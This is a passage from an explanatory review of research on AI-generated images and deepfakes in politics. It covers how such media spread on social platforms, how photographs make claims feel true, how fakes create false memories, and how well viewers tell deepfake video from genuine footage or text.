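On Reddit, too, AI images alone did not bring higher scores. Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, studied 5,660 posts from five communities. Posts with AI images and no misinformation had an average score of 1,809, against 35,567 for misinformation without AI images and 22,991 for posts with both. Posts with both belonged to the longest repost chains, which averaged 27 posts, compared with about five for AI images alone and fewer than three for misinformation alone. However, software labelled the posts, and human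 reviewers agreed with its misinformation labels only about 80% of the time.

Among false posts, those with AI-generated images are more likely to go viral than those with edited images or misleading captions. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) defines a viral post as one in the top 1% for interactions that month, and scores each category by dividing its share of viral posts by its share of all posts. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. AI-generated images scored 1.56, edited images 1.02 and images with misleading captions 0.91. If AI images made up 10% of the misinformation, they would make up nearly 16% of the viral misinformation.

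This is compatible with the results from Instagram and Canada, because the generated pictures were competing with different material. An election picture on Instagram in July 2024 competed with photographs of the attempt to assassinate Trump. A generated falsehood in the misinformation study competed only with other falsehoods, many of them old photographs with new captions. Generated pictures can be more eye-catching than other falsehoods and still get less attention than genuine news.

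### Why a share is not a vote of belief

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that pictures can spread without convincing people. The study covers 82,076 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's system for adding corrections. The AI-generated posts were significantly more likely to go viral than the others, even though they more often came from smaller accounts. They were also more often entertaining, and seemed less believable and less harmful.

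Some of that difference may come from how posts enter the data. An obviously generated picture from a small account may attract a correction only once it has become popular, and the pictures that nobody noticed are missing. But this selection doesn't easily explain why the more viral group was also less believable. Amusement explains it more easily, because people can enjoy sharing a picture of a politician as a superhero without thinking it is real.

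People also share pictures to show which side they are on. In Chang's data, accounts that leaned Democratic used AI more to support their own party, while those that leaned Republican used it more to attack the other one. A supporter who reposts a generated portrait of a heroic candidate is expressing loyalty. Opponents may repost the same portrait to mock it, and the share count includes both. Replies and the text people add when they share would help distinguish them, though sarcasm is hard to classify and most people who like a post write nothing.

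Engagement can still lead later viewers to believe a picture is real. Miskolczi's study of AI images on Facebook, described in PsyPost's *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI generated images on Facebook*, found that users were more likely to trust a picture that already had thousands of likes and comments. Many of the commenters wanted company or a reply, and bots had written some of the comments. A birthday greeting from a lonely person or a bot can therefore help convince the next viewer that the person in a generated picture exists.

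## How pictures make claims feel true and create false memories

Visible likes can affect what people believe, and so can a photograph, which can make a claim seem true without proving anything about it. Claims also seem truer when people have encountered them before, and people can come to remember events that never happened. Researchers found most of these effects with ordinary photographs and plain text, long before image generators existed, so it isn't clear how far they apply to synthetic imagery.

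### A photograph that proves nothing

Few people know that macadamia nuts and peaches belong to different evolutionary families. People are more likely to believe the claim that they belong to the same family when it appears beside a photograph of macadamia nuts, even though the photograph shows nothing about the nuts' ancestry. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, named this the truthiness effect, after the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut.

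In one trivia experiment, 70 students in New Zealand judged claims true or false as quickly as they could without making errors. Half of the claims appeared with a photograph of what they described. The students judged more of these claims true than claims without photographs, but the effect was clear only for difficult claims, which people get right about half the time.

Two other experiments in the paper show that a photograph can increase belief in a claim even when it provides no evidence for it. Students saw celebrities' names, half of them with a photograph of the person at work. One group judged the claim that each celebrity was alive, and another group judged the claim that each was dead. A photograph of John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, standing at a podium might suggest that he is alive, but not that he is dead. Yet photographs increased belief in both claims, mainly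 for names the students hardly knew.

Across the paper's four experiments, the extra material explained 5% to 19% of the variation in students' leaning towards "true" that other factors left unexplained, with a figure of 9% in the trivia experiment. A later paper by the same group (Newman, Garry and colleagues), *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, allows a plainer estimate. It reports three online experiments with about 200 Americans in each. The pooled result implies that someone who would call 50% of difficult claims true without a photograph would call about 56% true with one (95% confidence interval 54% to 59%). Each person saw eight claims with a related photograph, so the photographs added about half a "true" answer per person.

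The photographs made people more likely to judge claims true but did not consistently change how well they told true claims from false ones. A campaign that illustrates an accurate claim should therefore gain as much as one that illustrates a lie.

The effect also persists after viewing. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) tested this with claims such as "The Mona Lisa has no eyebrows", and The Jury Expert's *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (2013) reports that the effect lasts up to two days.

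### Why ease feels like truth

The usual explanation for why pictures make claims feel true is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. For example, a photograph of macadamia nuts quickly brings the nuts to mind, which makes a claim about them easier to think about. People then mistake that ease for a sign that the claim is true.

If this is right, a picture shouldn't be essential. In another experiment from the 2012 paper, some students read a short description of a celebrity instead of seeing a photograph. The description of John Key would have listed his sex, race and hair, along with the words "political leader" and "podium". Descriptions increased belief about as much as photographs did. In *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, Newman, Sanson and colleagues (2014) found that claims also seem truer when they come from people whose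 names are easy to say.

People may also search a picture for evidence that a claim is true. One volunteer who was thinking aloud accepted the macadamia claim because the nuts "kind of look like peaches". To separate this explanation from fluency, Newman and colleagues put claims beside unrelated photographs, such as the macadamia claim beside a trash can. If fluency affects belief, the trash can should lower it by making the claim harder to take in. Belief should stay the same if people are searching for evidence, since nobody would look to a trash can for facts about nuts. Belief fell slightly when every photograph a person saw was unrelated, but didn't change when related and unrelated photographs were mixed, so both processes may be at work.

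Two further experiments, with 301 people in each, produced the more important finding for politics. Each person saw related photographs with every claim, unrelated photographs with every claim, or no photographs at all. The truthiness effect disappeared, with a pooled estimate close to zero. Fluency can account for this, because a claim feels easy only in comparison with others that feel harder. Alternatively, people may pay attention to photographs as a clue only when some claims have them and others don't.

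If either explanation is right, a related picture should add more credibility on X, where posts with and without pictures appear side by side, than on Instagram, where every post has a picture. This is an extrapolation from trivia questions, but it is a reason not to apply the 6-point figure to every platform.

### The brain scans that hardly persuaded anyone

In a 2008 experiment, readers agreed more with a news article about brain scanning when an image of a brain appeared beside it. The result seemed to show that a picture could make a whole argument more persuasive. Scholars in many fields cited it, and some worried about how brain scans might influence juries.

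In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried ten times to repeat the original finding, with 1,971 people in total. Newman and Garry, who had led the truthiness research, were on the team and had hoped to build on the finding. Participants read the original BBC article with or without the brain image. The article suggested that brain scans could detect lies, and participants rated their agreement with this conclusion from 1 to 4.

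The image raised agreement by 0.26 points in the original experiment. When Michael and colleagues combined the original data with their own, the estimated increase fell to 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). An increase of that size is about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the image had little or no influence.

The original experiment found a larger effect, but it had only about 108 participants, so the difference is most likely due to chance. In both experiments, each person saw only one version of the article. The truthiness effect disappears under this design, but the design is unlikely to explain the difference because both experiments used it.

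A brain scan may also be a poor test of pictures in general. Michael and colleagues suggest that it brings little to mind for someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are, whereas most people can connect a photograph of a politician to things they already know. The article's text was also full of neuroscience, which may have persuaded readers before the image could. The team also retested another finding from 2008, that neuroscience language makes bad explanations more satisfying. This one replicated, with the language adding 0.40 points on a 7-point scale.

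### Pictures beside news headlines

Political claims usually reach people as headlines or posts, which they can judge partly by the source and by what they already know. In *Pictures and repeated exposure increase perceived accuracy of news headlines*, Smelter and Calvillo (2020) ran four experiments in which 659 people rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. Participants rated headlines with pictures as more accurate, by a similar amount whether the headlines were true or false. So the truthiness effect extends from trivia to news, again as a general bias towards belief.

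Pictures do not always make claims feel more true. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020) asked students in Norway and Germany to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Some statements had a related picture, and the third experiment presented the statements as Facebook posts. Pictures raised the average rating by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 points in the three experiments, differences that could easily be due to chance. Other cues had much larger effects in the Facebook version, where the name and logo of a real news source added 0.41 points compared with no source, and having read the statement before added 0.25.

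These experiments were too small to rule out a truthiness effect of the usual size. Nadarevic and colleagues put the average effect in earlier research at 0.23 standard deviations, but they planned their experiments, with 64 to 91 people in each, to detect effects about twice that large. All three differences were also in the expected direction. But the pictures had very little effect even on statements without a source, where people had less other information to judge by. In a real feed, who posted a claim probably matters more than whether a related picture appears beside it.

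Nadarevic and colleagues also cite research by Cardwell and colleagues in which photographs increased belief in positive claims but not in negative ones. If that holds for politics, an irrelevant picture would increase belief in a candidate's boast more than in an attack on an opponent. Many of the best-known AI-generated ads of 2026 were attacks.

The pictures in those ads also differ from the macadamia photograph because they often look like evidence. The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong appeared to show her weeping, rather than just illustrating a claim that she wept. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) studied pictures that varied in how much evidence they seemed to provide. They wrote a false headline for each of 20 photograph-like images that people had made with Midjourney, an image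 generator, and added 20 true headlines with real photographs. The headlines covered animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange events, but not politics.

A group of 212 Americans saw headlines paired with images. They first rated, from 0 to 10, how realistic and how surprising each image was, and how much evidence it gave for its headline. Then they saw the same pairs again and rated how much they believed each headline, also from 0 to 10. Belief in false headlines was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence. It did not vary with how surprising the image was.

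This design can't establish that realism causes belief, although the paper's title suggests that it does. Guo and colleagues relied on each person's own ratings of realism instead of randomly assigning people a crude or polished version of the same picture. Someone who already finds a story plausible may judge its picture more realistic for that reason. The experiment also can't show how much belief the images added, because no one rated a headline without having seen its image.

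People were poor at telling the true headlines from the false ones. On a scale of 0 to 10, they gave the true ones an average of 4.81 and the false ones 4.14, a gap of 0.67 points. Another 150 people rated the headlines without first rating the images, and their gap was only 0.37 points because they believed the false headlines more. Looking closely at a picture may therefore help a little, but the two groups took part in separate experiments and may have differed in other ways.

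People who knew more about the internet were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and people inclined to believe conspiracy theories were worse. A test of analytical thinking, using puzzles with tempting wrong answers, did not reliably predict how well people did. All the false headlines came with generated images and all the true ones with real images, so some participants may have succeeded by spotting the generated images rather than judging the stories.

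Corrections worked well in the short run. After participants learned which headlines were false, their average belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and a convincing image did not make the correction less effective. But the researchers had just asked participants to answer based on what they had learned, so part of the drop may reflect people following instructions. Whitehead, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words*, found that corrections of misinformation were no more effective when related pictures were added.

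### Seeing the same picture again

Repetition has a larger and more dependable effect on belief than illustration. In the standard experiment, people read a list of statements, wait for minutes or weeks, and then judge the truth of a mixture of old and new ones. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, report that repetition raises judged truth by about 0.5 standard deviations on average, roughly twice the usual truthiness effect. Repetition works for trivia, rumours and fake news, and it affects even professional fact-checkers. Warnings weaken the effect but don't remove it.

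Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, tested whether repetition also makes pictures more credible. Their study is a registered report, so a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the results were known. This makes it much harder for researchers to search their data for a publishable result, or for the journal to reject the study because it found no effect.

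Grinfeld and colleagues showed participants genuine and AI-generated images, then asked them to judge the credibility of a set that mixed those images with new ones. Participants found the repeated images more credible than the new ones, whether genuine or generated, and the effect was consistent across categories of image. Fluency, the ease with which people process information, is the standard explanation for why repeated statements seem truer, but Grinfeld and colleagues leave open whether it also explains the effect for pictures.

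Popularity can make a picture more believable through repeated exposure, as well as through its visible count of likes. A picture that people first share as a joke may reach the same user five times in a week, and by the fifth time it may look more like something that happened. News reports that reprint a fake to debunk it add to the repetition, though they also supply a correction.

The effect of repetition may also depend on what people are thinking about when they first see a claim. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, showed people illustrated news headlines and asked some to rate how interesting the headlines were and others to rate how truthful they were. Later, the people who had rated interest judged the repeated headlines more accurate than new ones, while those who had rated truthfulness showed no reliable difference.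 Both experiments, with 575 people in total, showed this pattern, although in the first the gap between the groups could have been due to chance. People who scroll through memes for fun are more like the group that rated interest, so repetition may affect them more.

Earlier exposure can also make a fake less believable. In their fourth experiment, Nadarevic and colleagues found that people were less likely to believe a headline if they had recently read a similar one that contradicted it. By the same logic, people who had already seen the genuine photograph of Levy Armstrong's arrest should have found the weeping version less credible, but the experiment tested contradictory wording, not pictures.

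### How a picture becomes a memory

Believing that something happened is different from remembering it. One person may believe a protest turned violent because they read it on a website, while another remembers watching the violence on the evening news. The second person will probably be harder to correct, because the memory feels like first-hand knowledge.

People rebuild a memory each time they recall it, and the rebuilt memory can include information they learned later. *Face/Off*, a paper on deepfakes of films, describes a classic experiment in which people watched a recording of a car accident. People gave higher speeds when asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" than when the question used "hit". They were also more likely to report broken glass, though there was none in the recording. One explanation is the source-monitoring framework, which treats remembering as an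 inference about where a mental image came from. A person who has seen a doctored photograph may later picture the scene, forget its source, and attribute it to real news coverage.

Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007), in *Changing History*, showed Italians either original or doctored photographs of two well-known protests, the 1989 protest in Tiananmen Square and a 2003 march in Rome against the Iraq war. In the altered Tiananmen picture, crowds of onlookers flanked the lone man facing the tanks. The researchers added riot police and a masked protester to the picture of the peaceful Rome march. People who saw the altered Rome picture remembered the march as more violent, with more damage to property, than people who saw the original, and said they would be less inclined to join future protests. Both groups saw a photograph of the same event, so the difference comes from the alteration. But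 the march did take place, and adding violence to the memory of a real event may be easier than creating a memory of an event that never happened.

In *False Memories of Fabricated Political Events*, Frenda, Knowles and colleagues (2013) asked 5,269 people, mostly readers of the online magazine Slate, about political events, each shown with a photograph. Each person was asked about three real events and one of five fabricated ones. About half said they remembered the fabricated event happening, and 27% said they had seen it on the news. Conservatives were more likely to falsely remember Barack Obama shaking hands with the president of Iran, while liberals were more likely to falsely remember George W. Bush on holiday with a baseball star during Hurricane Katrina.

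According to the news outlet Coda Story, a study of more than 3,000 people in the week before Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum also found that participants were more likely to report remembering a fabricated story if it fitted their views. A false memory can therefore come from what a voter already believes about a politician, which limits how much it can change that voter's opinion.

Every fabricated event in the Slate study had a photograph, so the 50% figure doesn't show what the photographs contributed. This problem is common. *Individual differences in susceptibility to false memories for COVID-19 fake news*, for example, also put a photograph beside every invented story, because earlier work suggested that photographs may increase false memories. That may be a sensible way to get more false memories, but it means the study can't test the photographs' effect. *Photographs and the Misinformation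 Effect*, by Bogart, Loftus and colleagues, did test it. Misleading information distorted people's memories as usual, but photographs did not increase the number of "true" answers.

### Deepfakes of Irish politicians

In two experiments for *Deepfake false memories*, Gillian Murphy and other researchers at University College Cork gave 682 people invented news stories as text alone, with a photograph or with a deepfake video. Some people falsely remembered the invented events after watching the videos, but the videos did not consistently produce more false memories than the other formats. Murphy's team then showed 436 people deepfake clips from film remakes that don't exist, including *The Matrix* with Will Smith. Lero, the Irish research centre behind the work, reports in *Deepfake videos prompt false memories of films in half of participants* that about half remembered the fake remakes.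 Written descriptions of the remakes had a similar effect.

The team's next study, *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025), found a larger gap. A first-year undergraduate with no special training made the study's deepfakes about Irish politicians with tools he found online. The invented stories were plausible and damaging, and targeted Simon Harris, then a senior government minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. Each of the 443 participants saw one fabricated story between two true ones. After each story, they said whether they remembered the event, what they thought of the politician and whether they would vote for him or her.

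In *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, Hedrih (2025) reports that 6% of people falsely remembered an event after reading about it in text alone. The figure was 14% for audio or video deepfakes and 25% for a better deepfake made with a paid service.

About 6 in every 100 people who read the story as text alone reported a false memory. After subtracting this baseline, the paid deepfake added about 19 percentage points and the free versions about 8. Some of the baseline is probably guesswork or confusion with real stories, since politicians often do embarrassing things and few people keep track of them all.

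Audio did as well as the video made with free tools, at 14%, which suggests that hearing a familiar voice mattered at least as much as seeing a moving face. But the free tools may just have made poor video.

The higher figure for paid video suggests that quality matters. If so, results from free tools in 2025 probably understate what current tools can do, because video generators have become better and cheaper. But the comparison is imprecise. If the 443 people were split evenly between text, audio, free video and paid video, each group had about 110. The margin of error on the 11-point gap between free video (14%) and paid video (25%) would then be about 10 points either way, so the true gap could be tiny or around 20 points. The 19-point gap between paid video and text is much more certain.

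A larger study from the same university found almost no difference between deepfakes and text. According to The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories*, more than 2,000 people saw invented stories in which Harris, McDonald or Micheál Martin said something damaging about housing. Participants formed false memories after 23% of the deepfakes and 22% of the text versions. The text rate was nearly four times the 6% in the smaller study, perhaps because almost every Irish politician has said something about housing that a voter could half remember. Such a familiar story may feel like a memory even without video, in which case deepfakes would have an advantage mainly when the story is less expected.

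Neither study shows how long such memories last in ordinary life. Murphy and colleagues told participants the truth afterwards and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories when they retested 300 people. That is reassuring about the experiment's ethics and about prompt corrections, but many voters never see a correction. When asked to look for fakes, 76% to 78% of people who did not yet know which stories were false picked out the fabricated one. A third also called a true story fake, so some of that success came from general suspicion.

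The effects on voting were smaller and less consistent than the effects on memory. Hedrih reports that the paid deepfake of Harris reduced people's stated willingness to vote for him by 23%, and the audio version by 31%. The researchers put the reduction at "up to 20%" in their summary, so its exact size is uncertain. The fakes about McDonald did not change voting intention. In the larger study, willingness to vote for the politician fell by 4% among people who watched a deepfake and by 13% among those who read the same invented story as text.

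## Whether fabricated footage is believed more than text or genuine video

In the larger of the Irish studies, a written story produced about as many false memories as a deepfake video of the same invented remark. In a 2026 survey, however, 54 experts gave video deepfakes the highest threat rating of any form of AI disinformation (*Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, 2026). For politics, their ratings of video and audio were too close to show which they considered the greater threat.

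The realism hypothesis holds that people trust what looks like a recording more than a written report of the same event. The proposed reason is a mental shortcut called the realism heuristic, in which people trust sound and moving pictures because these resemble the real world more closely than written words do. If that is right, people should find genuine video more believable than a transcript, and fabricated video more believable than fabricated text, as long as they don't notice anything wrong with the video.

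### Genuine video against a transcript

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested the hypothesis on 72 genuine clips, of which 48 were professionally made political ads and 24 were popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. In the spring of 2021, 7,609 Americans each received up to four messages. For each message, they were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the visuals, or get no information.

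The researchers measured belief and persuasion separately. For example, after watching a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, people rated how sure they were that he had actually said this and how much they agreed that public college should be free.

Compared with the transcript, video raised belief that the event had happened by 0.26 standard deviations for the ads and 0.28 for the COVID-19 clips. It raised agreement by only 0.08 and 0.11. If answers follow a bell curve, watching the video would move someone from the middle of the transcript group to about the 60th percentile on belief, but only the 53rd or 54th on agreement. Age, party and political knowledge made no consistent difference.

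Reading a transcript also raised agreement compared with getting no information, by 0.07 standard deviations for the ads and 0.14 for the COVID-19 clips. Watching the footage instead of reading the transcript raised agreement further by about the same amount.

The experiment probably exaggerated the advantage of video, because a transcript is duller than a well-written article. But participants had to look at whatever they received, whereas in a real feed people may stop for a video and scroll past a paragraph.

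The gap between belief and persuasion may also be smaller for scandals than for policy. Few people will change their minds about tuition fees just because they are sure Sanders talked about them, but a voter who is sure a candidate used a slur has a new reason to dislike that candidate.

### One invented scandal in several formats

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested whether fabricated video has the same advantage. They made their deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. In the fall of 2020, they showed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed containing real stories about the candidates in that year's Democratic presidential primary.

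WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers added a deepfake video of an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, to the feed some participants saw. Others got the scandal as audio, text or a skit by an impersonator, and the rest saw either a campaign attack ad or no extra item. According to the trade group Digital Content Next, the invented scandals included Warren calling Joe Biden a pedophile and Warren calling Donald Trump one.

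The scandal deceived 42% of the people who watched the video, 44% of those who heard the audio and 42% of those who read the text. If the six groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 950 people, and the margin of error on the difference between any two was about 4.4 percentage points either way. Video could therefore have had a small advantage that the experiment did not detect.

The fabricated video almost certainly did not have the advantage that Wittenberg and colleagues found for genuine video. An advantage of 0.26 standard deviations would have raised the share deceived from 42% to about 52%, which an experiment of this size should have detected.

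The similarity between formats is more informative than the 42% itself. A few lines of text deceived as many people as a professionally made deepfake, so most of the deception must have come from the story. Lucas attributes the results largely to party loyalty, because people tend to doubt a scandal that makes their own side look bad, whatever the evidence. Knowing more about politics did not help participants spot the fakes, and those aged 65 or older did not do worse than younger participants.

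### Looking for the fake

The same participants then watched eight news videos and tried to tell the deepfakes from the genuine clips. Beforehand, some learned whether their feed had contained a deepfake, and some received a short lesson in media literacy. Barari and colleagues report that such measures sometimes reduced the effects of deepfakes, but only somewhat.

Even the most politically knowledgeable participants classified only about 60% of the videos correctly. Accuracy depended heavily on what the person in the video was doing. Only 21% of participants spotted a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, but 89% spotted one of Trump announcing his resignation before the election. This is a problem for anyone making a fake, because a more damaging scene is usually less believable.

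People also rejected many of the genuine clips. In one, a microphone caught Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president about a deal after the election. Half of Republicans believed it was authentic, compared with 20% of Democrats. Another genuine clip showed Trump urging people to take precautions against COVID-19, and 81% of Republicans believed it was authentic, compared with 58% of Democrats. Party affected judgements of genuine clips more than those of deepfakes.

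In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) separated the words of a speech from its sound and pictures. They used 32 speeches by Trump and Biden, half real and half fabricated. The fabricated speeches, made in 2022 or earlier, combined an actor's voice with footage in which software had altered the speaker's lips. Participants received each speech as a transcript, an audio clip, silent footage or the full video, sometimes with subtitles.

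In the first experiment, 501 people judged whether the speeches were real, knowing that half were fake. They were right 57% of the time with transcripts, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 64% with silent footage, 81% with audio and 86% with full video. Sound and pictures helped people identify both real and fabricated speeches, but helped more with the fabricated ones.

This may not contradict Barari and colleagues' finding that video and text were equally deceptive, because they measured how many people believed one false story, while Groh and colleagues measured how well people separated real speeches from false ones. Someone reading a transcript can only judge whether the words sound like Trump. Someone watching footage has more to go on, because a familiar face and voice make a real speech more credible, and stiff lips or an odd accent can expose a fake.

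The Warren video's resemblance to a real recording may have convinced some viewers while its flaws put others off, leaving average belief close to that for text. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, but it would account for both results.

People also notice less when nobody has told them to look for fakes. In another experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind after each speech. Viewers expressed suspicion in 32.4% of their responses to deepfake videos and 6% of their responses to real ones. For transcripts, the figures were 7.3% for fakes and 4.8% for real ones. People still suspected fakes more often in video than in text, but about two-thirds of the responses to deepfake videos expressed no suspicion. When the researchers asked other people directly about the same fakes, those people identified 72% of them.

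Detection rates depend on the audience too. Groh and colleagues showed 12 of the clips from Barari's detection task to 302 new participants, who correctly identified 83% of the deepfakes and 85% of the genuine videos. Barari's most knowledgeable participants managed only 60% in 2020. The new participants came from a different survey pool, saw the videos without an imitation news feed around them, and had probably heard more about deepfakes. Obama's remark to the Russian president was the genuine video they most often misjudged.

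### Synthetic speakers against real ones

In June 2026, researchers at Utah Valley University published a comparison of deepfakes with authentic video, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026). They asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional ballot initiative about federal housing assistance. Each person then watched a real or synthetic speaker argue for or against it and answered the question again. Participants did not know until afterwards that the video might be a deepfake.

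Students made the deepfakes with publicly available tools. According to TechBuzz News (2026), they filmed two researchers reading the same script and used AI to replace one researcher's face and voice with the other's. Viewers of the real and synthetic versions therefore heard the same argument.

Opinions changed by similar amounts in both groups, and the synthetic speakers seemed as trustworthy and knowledgeable as the real ones. The researchers concluded that deepfakes influenced voters "just as effectively as real media". Their experiment doesn't support a claim this strong, because it had no control group that saw no video, and some people change their answer just because they are asked the same question twice.

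Their measure of opinion change also ignored direction. It was the absolute difference between each person's first and second answers, so someone the video persuaded and someone it annoyed into taking the opposite view would both count as influenced.

The Utah experiment's sample was small for a claim of equal persuasive power. If half the participants saw a deepfake, the margin of error on the difference was about ±0.16 standard deviations. In Wittenberg's experiment, watching a genuine political ad changed agreement by about 0.15 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing. The measures are not identical, but the Utah experiment could plausibly have missed a large difference in persuasive power.

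The findings on detection are stronger. Only 16.4% of people who watched a deepfake identified it as one, while 58.7% thought it was real and about a quarter were unsure. KUER's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* (2026) reports that only 16% could tell a real video from an imitation, but that figure covers only people who watched a deepfake.

KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) reports that 50% of viewers recognised the real videos as real. The overall totals in the university's report imply about 54%, if equal numbers saw each kind of video. On either figure, viewers were at least as likely to accept a deepfake as a genuine video. Even among those who felt very or extremely confident about a deepfake, 58% were wrong and 16% were right.

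These conditions favoured a fake. Viewers didn't know either researcher, so they couldn't compare the face and voice with earlier recordings, and an ordinary argument about housing gave them little reason for suspicion. A deepfake of Warren insulting Biden lacks both advantages, because many viewers know her face and voice and the insult itself could make them suspicious.

In an earlier experiment that Groh and colleagues describe, by contrast, participants found a deepfake of a Dutch politician significantly less credible than the real video it was adapted from. Some mentioned unnatural mouth movements, and others thought the words didn't fit the politician. In a companion study, the deepfake was no more persuasive than the text alone.

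### Whether better fakes change the answer

Visible or audible flaws can make a video less credible even when it contains no scandal. In a September 2023 experiment reported in *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), Americans watched an educational video about viruses, presented by an actor they did not know. Some saw a noticeably flawed deepfake version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. The analysis included 365 people, and viewers found the deepfakes less credible than the original.

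Viewers did not find the deepfakes harder to follow, so processing fluency can't easily explain the drop in credibility. They may have become suspicious. But in another of the experiments, a double-image effect made without AI also reduced credibility, so a technical fault may be enough to lower trust in a video even when it doesn't suggest deception. If flaws made the older deepfakes less credible, newer ones with fewer flaws should be believed more.

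When Groh and colleagues improved their fakes with 2023 software, viewers caught 83% of the new deepfakes that still used an actor's voice, but only 72% of those with a synthetic copy of the president's voice. The speeches were the same, so the difference probably comes from the voice.

Viewers do worse still with some newer video. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge 18 real and 18 AI-generated silent clips of films, historical scenes and natural environments. Viewers correctly answered "AI" 43% of the time for clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from written descriptions, and 79% of the time for clips that another model had made by animating a still picture. These rates differ too much to give a single detection rate for AI-generated video.

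Viewers answered "AI" for 36% of the real clips and an average of 57% of the generated ones, or about 47% of all clips. Half the clips were generated, so these figures suggest that viewers were not biased towards suspecting AI, contrary to the researchers' conclusion.

| Study | Fakes | Fakes that viewers called real | Genuine clips that viewers called real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues | Presidents with actors' voices, 2022 or earlier | 13% | 85% |
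| Groh and colleagues | Presidents with synthetic voices, 2023 | 28% | 86% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3 clips made from text, 2025 | 57% | 64% |
| Amacher and colleagues | Unknown speakers with swapped faces and voices, published 2026 | 59% | 50% to 54% |

Viewers accepted genuine clips far more often than fakes in the oldest experiment, but not in the newest. Better technology probably explains part of the change, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Most Americans know how Trump and Biden look and sound, which helped Groh's participants. Sarfraz's clips had no sound, and only six of them came from Veo 3. In the Utah experiment, participants judged a single video from memory and could answer "unsure".

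Viewers were also poor at detecting fakes in many older studies. *DF26* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 56 studies that put human accuracy on AI-generated video near chance. *DF26* also provides 271 real videos of people speaking in public and 2,420 generated ones, made to match them with tools such as Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. Researchers could use these videos for a better test, repeating Groh's comparison of transcript, audio and video with recent fakes.

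Another of Groh's experiments suggests what such a test might find. The researchers took real footage of Trump and Biden and, for some participants, replaced the speaker's voice with an actor reading the same words. The 206 participants judged whether the voice was genuine. They were right about 85% of the time when they only heard the actor, but about 75% of the time when they also saw the real footage.

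Adding pictures had helped people detect older fakes, but here it made them more likely to accept the fake voice as real. The realism hypothesis predicts this for footage without visible flaws. Video may therefore become more deceptive than text as generators improve, though Barari and colleagues found no such difference in 2020.

Few experiments have compared recent fakes with text. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2024 and found that many did not compare deepfakes with text or any other kind of misinformation.

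*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) reports a December 2023 experiment with 982 Americans that compared false text with an AI-generated image and with real video taken out of context. The format did not affect how credible participants found a false story about the missing flight MH370. Results differed for a story about the war in Ukraine, so the effect of format may depend on the subject.

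*Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with three written versions of a scenario about international relations, one of them illustrated with AI images. The researchers expected the video to produce the strongest emotional reactions, but it did not. The study tested ways to present a scenario in a survey, not whether people would mistake the video for real footage.

Genuine video's advantage over text is a rough upper limit on what a perfect fake could gain from being a video, because viewers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to trust the fake more. In Wittenberg's experiments, real recordings scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher than transcripts on belief and 0.1 higher on agreement. The limit could be higher for a shocking scene than for those clips, most of which showed nothing surprising. It could also be lower now than in 2021 if people have become more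 suspicious of video in general.

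## Whether fabricated pictures damage candidates and widen party divisions

Researchers measure opinions of a politician separately from belief in a fabricated picture of her, because people who believe the picture may think no less of her and people who doubt it may still think less of her. Most experiments have found some damage to the target. Far fewer have tested whether fakes push the supporters of rival parties further apart. Damage to a candidate doesn't show that they do, because the voters who turn against her may be her own supporters.

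### A five-second joke about Christ

Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, ran one of the first experiments of this kind. In October 2019 they showed 278 Dutch adults a short television clip of a leading politician from the centre-right Christian Democrats (CDA). About half saw the real clip, and the rest saw an altered version in which he says, "But, as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it." The researchers collected about 25 hours of footage of the politician to make the five-second fake part.

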